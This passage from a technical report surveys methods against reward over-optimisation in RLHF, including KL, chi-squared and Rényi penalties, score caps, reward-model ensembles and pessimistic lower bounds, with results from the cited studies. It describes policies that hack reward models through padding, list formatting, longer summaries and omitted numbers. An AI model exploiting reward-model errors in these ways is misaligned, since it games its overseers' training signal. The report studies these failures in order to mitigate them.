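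Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved a version of this bound for differences between scores and built a training method on it. They also compared how far the best policy can drift under each penalty. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty allows an answer to become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty allows only about 1 + R/β times. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

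In the three-answer example, with a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence and β = 1, the best policy writes A 99.2 per cent of the time and C 0.8 per cent. Its average true reward is 0.97, compared with 0.37 under the best KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty works so well because the starting policy very rarely writes C. It would do much less to suppress an overrated answer that the starting policy writes often.

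Huang and colleagues developed χPO, which changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO) to add a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
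| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise at the standard setting (first row). χPO mainly helps when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long, and even its win rate fell when training increased from one pass to four at β = 0.05.

A chi-squared penalty limits the rise in average score only if the starting policy's scores have finite variance, and in the 1/t² example the variance is infinite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved limits for a wider family of penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, at order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalize large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. For any order above 1, a policy within a fixed divergence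 of the starting policy can raise its average score only by a bounded amount. Their proof covers some heavy tails, such as those that shrink like e^(−√t), but not power laws such as 1/t².

Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign, which changes the scores' size but not their ranking. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and typically levelled off. The same pattern appeared when a policy exploited real weaknesses in a reward model. However, they used the same penalty coefficient β for every order, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders may have helped partly because they penalized drift more strongly.

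### Limiting the states an agent reaches

An agent can stay close to its starting policy in each action and still, over many steps, reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that controls a simulated patient's insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

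They therefore penalise the difference between the situations that the two policies reach, using the chi-squared divergence between their distributions of states and actions. They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

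With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, using the best β for each. People wrote most of the proxy rewards by hand, so the results concern faulty rewards in general more than learned ones. In the insulin task, the starting policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) and a policy trained with no penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 and a chi-squared penalty on actions gave −74.8, no better than the starting policy. A chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

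For a chatbot that writes a single answer, limiting states is the same as limiting actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. That choice made little difference in the chatbot experiment, where the true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared, 16.81 with KL and 16.37 for the starting policy. The distinction between states and actions should matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. Limiting states also takes more work, because the divergence has no simple formula and a second network has to estimate it during training.

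A limit on states can also block good behaviour, since a better policy may have to reach new states too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in several small gridworlds by comparing a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the observed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, the policy trained on the true reward did not rank above both of the others at any penalty weight.

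### Capping the score

Capping scores deals more directly with impossibly high ones. If the true reward can't exceed 1, engineers can clip every higher score to 1, or pass scores through a function with a maximum. A score with both a floor and a ceiling is light-tailed, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. If all scores are between 0 and 1, a policy that moves K nats can raise its average score by at most √(K/2). For the 0.00015 nats in the second row of the 1/t² table, that limit is less than 0.01, compared with 20 for the uncapped score.

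The cap must apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues note that if designers cap only the average, a policy near the ceiling gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by earning more reward. It can keep both a high average and a low divergence by writing ordinary answers almost all the time and an extreme one very occasionally. They also warn that a cap can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades shares would learn to ignore the size of large profits and losses.

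A cap doesn't change the network's ranking, except that scores above the ceiling become equal. In the three-answer example, the best possible answer has a true reward of 2. Capping scores at 2 lowers C from 7 to 2, so no score is out of range, but C still ranks above A. The next table combines this cap with a KL penalty.

| β | Share of answers that are C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.74 |
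| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 9.9% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −2.91 |

The cap cuts C's lead over A from 6 points to 1, so a moderate penalty is enough to keep C rare. But the policy still switches to C if the penalty is weak enough. A cap also can't correct a wrong ranking inside the true range. For example, classifiers that judge success have outputs between 0 and 1, and they still give false positives.

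Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to limit scores. Their own method, Preference as Reward, subtracts the score of a reference answer from the starting policy and applies the logistic function:

new reward = σ(r̂(answer) − r̂(reference))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the answer to the reference. It rises quickly near the reference score, so the policy can learn from early improvements, and flattens out far above it. With a reference score of 0, answers A, B and C get 0.73, 0.27 and 0.999. The order is the same as before, so best-of-n would still choose C.

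They trained a two-billion-parameter policy and measured how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred its answers to the starting policy's, with a correction for length. After one pass through the training prompts, the win rates were:

| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
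| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits moved. As the policy's scores rose, the running average rose too, which raised the ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce over-optimisation, as did raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1.

Some of the benefit probably came from steadier training. The reinforcement learning algorithm in these runs uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. Preference as Reward made less difference with an algorithm that has no critic. It also made little difference for one of the four base models tested, which did not collapse without it.

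Fu and colleagues report that their method did little to improve the policy at its best point in training. It mainly kept the policy near that point for longer, so stopping at exactly the right moment mattered less. One would expect this from a change that limits the size of the scores without changing their order.

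## Ensembles of reward networks

Capping a network's scores leaves its ranking of answers almost unchanged, but an ensemble can change the ranking. An ensemble is a set of reward networks trained separately for the same task, with a rule for combining their scores. If one network scores an answer far too high and the others don't, the combined score can be much lower than that network's score.

The labels pull all the networks towards similar scores on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, the scores depend partly on chance details of training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so they are likely to differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models of three billion parameters each, which judged summaries of Reddit posts and differed only in their random seeds. The models were similarly accurate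 on held-out human comparisons, averaging 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they chose the same one only 43 per cent of the time if they came from the same pretraining run (the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text) and 26 per cent if they didn't.

### Rules for combining the scores

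Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

mean = (1/k) Σ r̂ᵢ

minimum = the lowest of r̂₁, …, r̂ₖ

variance penalty = mean − λ × variance of r̂₁, …, r̂ₖ

where k is the number of networks, r̂ᵢ is the score from network i, and λ determines how much disagreement costs. Take the clear answer A and the repeated stock phrase C from the earlier example. Suppose five networks have learned to score A well but have never seen anything like C.

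| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| C | −3 | 7, 3, 1, −1, −2 | 1.6 | −2 | −3.52 |

The mean still ranks C first because of the single score of 7. The other two rules rank A first. The minimum score exceeds the true reward only if every network overrates the answer. But a single network can cause a good answer to be rejected by underrating it.

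The best λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead, which avoids this problem and gives C a score of −1.6. Both penalties measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, whereas other methods derive a penalty from statistical confidence bounds.

Networks trained on comparisons also need a common zero point, because each one's scores include an arbitrary constant for every prompt. If one network's scores are 10 points below the others', it has the lowest score for every answer, and an ensemble that takes the minimum is no better than that one network. (The ranking by the mean doesn't change, because the constant shifts every answer's average equally.) Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores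 in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of the rewards implied by policies trained directly on comparisons. It first subtracts an average of each policy's implied rewards for the same prompt.

### How correlation weakens an ensemble

Suppose each of J networks makes errors with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between two networks' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is

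σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five networks and independent errors, the variance of the average is σ²/5, so averaging cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √5, or 2.24. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ², and the standard deviation falls only to 0.82σ. Adding more networks hardly helps, because the standard deviation can't fall below √0.6 σ, or 0.77σ.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set this formula beside one for disagreement. The expected variance between the networks' scores for an answer is

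σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

provided the networks have a common zero point. The table gives both results for σ = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average, 5 networks | The same, unlimited networks | Variance between the 5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

As the networks' errors become more correlated, the error of their average grows and they disagree less. Close agreement can therefore mean that the networks are all accurate or that they are all making the same mistake.

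Afrin and Shihab also derived a limit on how much selection can exploit the remaining error. Suppose the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the ensemble overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

apart from any constant that it adds to every answer to the prompt. The loss in true reward compared with the best of the K answers averages at most twice this amount. For K = 1,000 and σ = 1, the limit is 3.7 for one network, 3.1 for five with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.7 for five with independent errors. Put differently, a system could search 26,000 answers with the correlated ensemble before reaching the limit that applies to 1,000 answers with one network. With independent errors, it could search 10¹⁵.

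The limit also holds when earlier scores influence which answers the system tries next, but only if its assumptions about the errors still hold given everything the search has already found. Policy training can violate those assumptions because it moves the policy towards answers that the ensemble overrates.

### Results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment built from open models. A reward model with seven billion parameters served as the gold model and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Human raters often disagree, so in some experiments the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order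 of the training examples.

The main experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean did with noisy labels.

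Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01) prevented it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

Disagreement between the five proxies during training helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised the mean. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 per cent, even at λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had evidently found answers that only some of the proxies overrated.

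Adding a fourth proxy brought a clear gain, but a fifth added little. The two conservative rules still did better than a single proxy when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. These results are encouraging, but the gold model both labelled the data and graded the policies. If the gold model and the proxies all overrated long answers, a policy that learned to write needlessly long answers would still get a high grade.

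### Exploits that fool every member

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from five pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

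For the summarisation task, the table shows how often a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by best-of-64 higher than one from the starting policy.

| Parameters per network | Single network | Same pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
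| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

At every size, varying the pretraining at least doubled the gain from using an ensemble. The rule for combining the rewards mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

Ensembles didn't stop over-optimisation in reinforcement learning when the networks were small. When Eisenstein and colleagues used networks of 220 million parameters and weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the average reward, as measured by a larger reward model, fell. It dropped from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single network, from −0.39 to −1.31 with the mean of five networks from one pretraining run, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of five from different runs. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those comparisons,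 showed more over-optimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs and identified five habits that ensembles of 770-million-parameter networks had failed to prevent, even with different pretraining:

- The assistant gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
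- News summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which made them vaguer and harder to contradict.

Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble developed the same behaviors. For example, raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, and every network learned this preference, so the policies wrote summaries far longer than those in the data.

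Taking the minimum score doesn't help in the earlier example of answer length, where the training answers stopped at 200 words. Suppose five networks learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points per 100 words. For an answer of 800 words, their scores run from 7.2 to 8.8, so even the minimum is far above the true reward of −2, because all five networks increase the score with length. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, because all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

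A small test on school mathematics problems also found modest gains and little difference between the rules. Afrin and Shihab used five existing judges to choose among 32 solutions from a weak language model. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct solution for 10.0 per cent of 120 test problems. The minimum and the variance penalty each gave 10.8 per cent, a difference well within the noise. Ensembles of five beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so better selection could have found many more correct solutions.

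### Disagreement as a guide to error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows which new labels would be most useful, as it should if it shows where a reward model is wrong. The ensemble was trained on human comparisons of summaries. Its networks had 417 million parameters, started from the same pretrained model, and differed in their final layers and in which comparisons they trained on. At each step, the researchers drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and requested a label for the one the networks disagreed on most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

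To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew the exact probability of each label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three networks and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13 per cent of the variation in error. They suspect that the networks were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. This explanation fits the later results of Eisenstein and colleagues. It also fits the better results of Christiano and colleagues, who trained small networks from scratch and found that using disagreement to choose what to label helped in about three-quarters of their tasks.

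More varied networks would make disagreement more informative, but Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the networks share. Suppose five networks each overrate lists by 3 points. Five accurate networks would produce the same scores if lists deserved those extra points. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or an automatic check.

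The outside evidence has errors too. If researchers measure the ensemble's errors against a single noisy judge, the judge's noise looks like an error shared by every network. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges can correct for this if the judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. They turned this into a statistical guarantee on the loss from selection and tested it on the mathematics problems. The guarantee was valid but too loose to rule anything out, because it was based on only 80 pairs of solutions. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

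### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running five separate networks takes about five times as much computing as one. To reduce this, ensembles of large reward models usually share most of the network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to do this using a seven-billion-parameter model. In the first, the members share the language model and only the final layer is separate for each. In the second, each member also has its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the shared model.

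If the language model has M parameters, each final layer has L and each adapter has A, then three separate networks need 3(M + L) parameters. Three networks that share the language model but have separate final layers need M + 3L, and giving each its own adapter as well brings the total to M + 3L + 3A. L and A are much smaller than M. In best-of-n, the networks with adapters did as well as three separate networks. In reinforcement learning, three separate networks didn't fit in memory, and the networks with adapters did better than those with only separate final layers. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward made little difference.

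Ensemble members that share a pretrained model may also share its errors. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a term to the training objective to make the members' adapters differ, but this can't undo what the shared model learned in pretraining.

Another approach is to average the networks' weights, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) fine-tunes one pretrained model several times with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averages the resulting weights. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a network that performs poorly, but the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough together that the points between them are also good networks.

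The averaged network behaves much like an ensemble that averages scores, but it usefully gives less weight to features that few training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model, if a fraction p of runs learn a feature, averaging scores gives it a weight of p. Averaging weights gives it p², because the feature must survive averaging in both layers. A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, but one that 20 per cent learn drops from 0.2 to 0.04. When Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the averaged network memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same two networks, and it was slightly more accurate on summaries from new policies.

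A policy trained on an average of six networks beat one trained on the best single network 79.4 per cent of the time. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged this comparison, so the test couldn't detect errors in the labels. Averaging delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it, and averaging ten networks delayed it further without raising the peak. In the simplified model, a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, however misleading it is. Weight averaging also requires the networks to share pretraining, which rules out the kind of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found most valuable.

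Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, trained the variants together inside one model. They copied certain layers of a language model into eight "experts" and trained the whole model on comparisons. One expert is always active, and the model selects among the other seven for each token. After training, they merged the experts into one network by weighted averaging, giving the always-active expert a fixed weight of 0.75. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring was just as fast, whereas an ensemble of four took about four times as long.

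In reinforcement learning, the merged model generally led to higher gold rewards than the ensembles or WARM, though the gold reward still fell after its peak. When a language model compared the policies' answers, the advantage over a simple mean was small. The best version won 22.0 per cent of comparisons with the mean and lost 17.6 per cent, with the rest tied. A version that activated fewer experts in training lost more often than it won. The gold model was also trained on the same comparison data as the models it was used to evaluate.

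### Which errors an ensemble catches

An ensemble's ability to catch an error depends on whether the cause of the error differs between members. Random starting weights differ, so an ensemble can catch the spurious scores they cause, like those in the unvisited room of the two-room world, where averaging five networks lowered the highest scores.

Members of an ensemble can share an error if they all train on the same misleading comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' bandit, a worthless option won its only comparison by luck, and five networks fitted fully to the same data would all overrate it. Resampling the data separately for each network can help. A standard bootstrap sample omits any given comparison about 37 per cent of the time, so there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of five networks trains without the lucky win. The lowest of the five scores would then probably be low enough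 to rule the option out. But resampling also leaves each network with fewer distinct comparisons to learn from, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every network on all the data.

To reveal biases from pretraining, an ensemble needs members built on different families of base model. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma would disagree on the words about achievement and relationships that the two families score differently, but reward models all built on Llama might not. Varying the random seed for pretraining may not be enough, since Eisenstein and colleagues' five runs drew their text from the same collection and so could share its biases.

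Ensembles are least useful against spurious features that appear throughout the training set, such as the web addresses that raters usually rejected in Anthropic's comparisons. Networks trained with different seeds, resampled data and different pretraining would probably all learn to penalise web addresses, including correct ones. Adding more networks trained on the same comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of that penalty.

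## Conservative objectives that lower poorly supported scores

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is one way to judge an answer by a lower bound on its reward instead of by the best estimate. A lower bound is a value that the true reward probably exceeds. When little evidence supports an estimate, the margin of error is wide, so the lower bound is far below the estimate.

The simplest version computes a lower bound by subtracting 1/√n from an average of n observations, because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An answer that averages 0.7 over 100 observations has a lower bound of 0.6, while one that scored 1.5 on its only observation has a lower bound of 0.5. Ranking by the lower bound instead of the average therefore changes the system's choice from the second answer to the first.

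Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the true reward. If "chosen" is the answer with the highest lower bound and "best" is the one with the highest true reward, then

true(chosen) ≥ lower bound(chosen) ≥ lower bound(best) ≥ true(best) − 2 × penalty(best)

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best answer, however large the network's errors on the other answers. If the best answer has 100 observations, the loss is at most 0.2. Picking the answer with the highest estimate doesn't guarantee this, because the loss then also depends on the error in the chosen answer's estimate.

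### A lower bound from comparisons

A reward model scores all answers with the same weights, so comparing two answers also provides information about others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) derived lower bounds for this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is linear, θ·φ, where φ is a list of d numbers (features) describing a prompt and answer, and θ is a list of weights. In a language model, φ could be the activations just before the final layer. Training fits only θ, using the Bradley-Terry model, to give an estimate θ̂.

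For each of the n comparisons, let xᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features. The data covariance

S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

records how much the comparisons varied each combination of features. The confidence set then contains every θ for which

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(S + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f

Here λ is a small constant, and f shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The true weights are in this set with high probability. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in the others. For a single answer, the lowest reward that any weights in the set can give is

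θ̂·φ − f × √(φᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹φ)

If m of the comparisons were between items that differed by 1 in some feature, and no other feature varied with it, the penalty for that feature is proportional to 1/√m, as in the simple rule.

Comparisons only show how answers differ, so they can't be used to estimate the weight of a feature that all the compared answers share. The formula would penalise every answer heavily for that feature. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues subtract the features of a common reference answer from those of each answer before applying the penalty.

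Their proof that the ordinary estimate can fail uses four options and two relevant features. The proof doesn't name the features, but suppose one is padding, with a true weight of −1, and the other is a worked example, with a true weight of 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between two padded answers, one with an example and one without. In the remaining comparison, the padded answer without an example is compared with a plain answer and has a 27 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, that single result inflates the estimated weight on padding, as in the earlier three-armed bandit. Only a cap on the overall size of the weights keeps the estimate finite, at about 1.36.

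The table shows this case with 10,000 comparisons between the padded answers and a penalty of 4/√m, about two standard errors for the value of an example.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, with example | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| Padded, no example | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| Plain, no example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, with example | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

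A policy that maximizes the fitted rewards writes the padded answer with an example and loses 1.0. More comparisons between the padded answers don't help, because they give no information about the effect of padding. With large samples, the average loss is therefore about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

The plain answer with an example has the highest lower bound, and it is also the best answer. No rater saw it, but comparisons between padded answers showed how much an example adds. With only 100 such comparisons, the penalty on an example would be 0.4, and the pessimistic policy would write the plain answer without one, for a loss of 0.1. The policy's loss is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by √n.

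This guarantee requires coverage: the comparisons must have tested the features of the best policy's answers. Suppose instead that padding is worth +1, so that the padded answer with an example is the best, at 1.1. The padded answer probably wins its single comparison with the plain one, and that result gives the same fitted rewards and lower bounds as before. The pessimistic policy again writes the plain answer with an example, which now falls 1.0 short of the best, however many times raters compare the padded answers. Without coverage of the best policy, the theorem guarantees only that the pessimistic policy will do nearly as well as any policy the data do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given degree of coverage.

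The bound also relies on the true reward being linear. In the earlier example of answer length, each extra 100 words was worth 1 point in training, but the true reward of an 800-word answer was −2. If 10,000 comparisons had measured the value of 100 words to within 0.04, the lower bound for 800 words would be about 7.7. The bound would be this high because the comparisons support the rule well within the range they cover, and a linear model extends the rule to all lengths with no added uncertainty about whether it still holds.

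Zhu and colleagues' error bound for neural networks includes a term that doesn't vanish as the data grow. They point to several practical approximations, including Conservative Q-Learning, and regard the KL penalty as a form of pessimism.

### Lowering whatever a search turns up

Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced Conservative Q-Learning in 2020 for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour. The agent therefore can't try an action to check its estimated value. This estimate, Q(s, a), is the predicted total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves it towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action. The policy picks that next action because its estimate is high, so one overrated action also inflates the estimates for the actions that lead to it.

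The method adds a term to the training loss:

α × (log Σₐ e^Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions)

The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate in the state, so reducing it mostly lowers the estimate for whichever action currently looks best. The other part of the objective raises the estimates for recorded actions. The two parts nearly cancel when the action that looks best is also the recorded one, but if it is unrecorded, nothing offsets the reduction.

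Conservative Objective Models, proposed by Trabucco, Kumar, Geng and Levine in 2021, apply the idea to design problems, such as finding a better protein using a fixed table of tested ones. A network learns to predict the measured values. During training, the method alters recorded designs step by step in whatever direction raises the prediction. It then subtracts the average prediction for the recorded designs from the average for the altered ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the loss.

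In the earlier example of a robot pouring water, the training examples stopped at one glassful, but the network gave an impossibly high score of 7 for pouring seven. A search that starts from a recorded pour moves past one glassful because the predicted score keeps rising, and the extra term then lowers the predictions there. These predictions can fall without changing the network's output for any training example, so lowering them doesn't worsen the fit to the labels. But the method doesn't use the true rewards for these larger pours, so it would lower their scores even if pouring more really were better.

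Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do something similar for language. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step it runs best-of-n on a batch of prompts and adjusts the model to reduce

(average score of the winners − average score of reference answers) + β × comparison loss

The reference answers come from a policy that imitates the training data. The comparison loss keeps the model's predictions consistent with the raters' choices. In the report's three-answer example, comparisons with the vague answer B support the score of the clear answer A. No comparison involves the repeated stock phrase C, so PET can lower its score.

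Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts. With best-of-n, PET raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. They also trained a policy on the PET reward model by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point and still did about as well as or better than policies from direct preference optimisation and χPO. This suggests that a KL penalty can rule out good policies merely because they are far from the starting point.

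PET has a guarantee like that of Zhu and colleagues, and it also depends on coverage. In practice, PET can directly lower the scores of overrated answers only if they appear in its samples. The starting policy writes C once in a thousand tries, so with eight draws per prompt, PET would sample C on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts.

### Estimating how well the data support an answer

Counting observations doesn't work for long answers, because almost every one is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a prediction error instead. They train a second network to reproduce the activity of one of the reward model's layers, using typical answers that the policy wrote to school mathematics problems. The second network does badly on answers unlike these, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest value of

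r̂(answer) − λ × squared prediction error

The error serves as a penalty here, whereas exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind as a bonus to draw agents towards unfamiliar situations.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a policy with three billion parameters. The first figure in each cell is for the best n, and the second is for n = 512.

| Problems | Reward only | Novelty penalty only | Both |
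|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline at large n. The 15.5 per cent gain that Yu and colleagues report is relative, comparing their peak of 82.6 with 71.5. At n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

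On the two harder sets, the penalty worked best on its own. Used alone, it picks the most typical answer, so adding the reward model's scores made the selection worse. Some of the gain from the penalty may have come from formatting. On one problem, adding the penalty moved a long wrong answer that ignored the requested format from 1st place to 996th out of 1,000. On a different problem, it moved a short correct answer in the requested format from 976th place to 1st.

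A larger second network had about half the prediction error but gave worse results. It reached at most 80.2 per cent at n = 512, while the small versions reached between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent. The larger network could predict the reward model's activity for unusual answers as well as ordinary ones, so its error no longer distinguished the two.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, check for support one token at a time. They train a language model to estimate how likely each next token is in the reward model's training data. A token with zero probability counts as unsupported, and policy training gives it the lowest possible value. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the method needs a cutoff above zero. Once a policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in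 ordinary training, whereas a lower bound reduces every score at least slightly.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores by pairing answers that policies wrote during training with the starting policy's answers. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91 per cent of pairs when the answers had only supported tokens, but on 58.10 per cent when they had unsupported ones. The share of answers with unsupported tokens also grew during training. However, the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and this method does not correct those errors.

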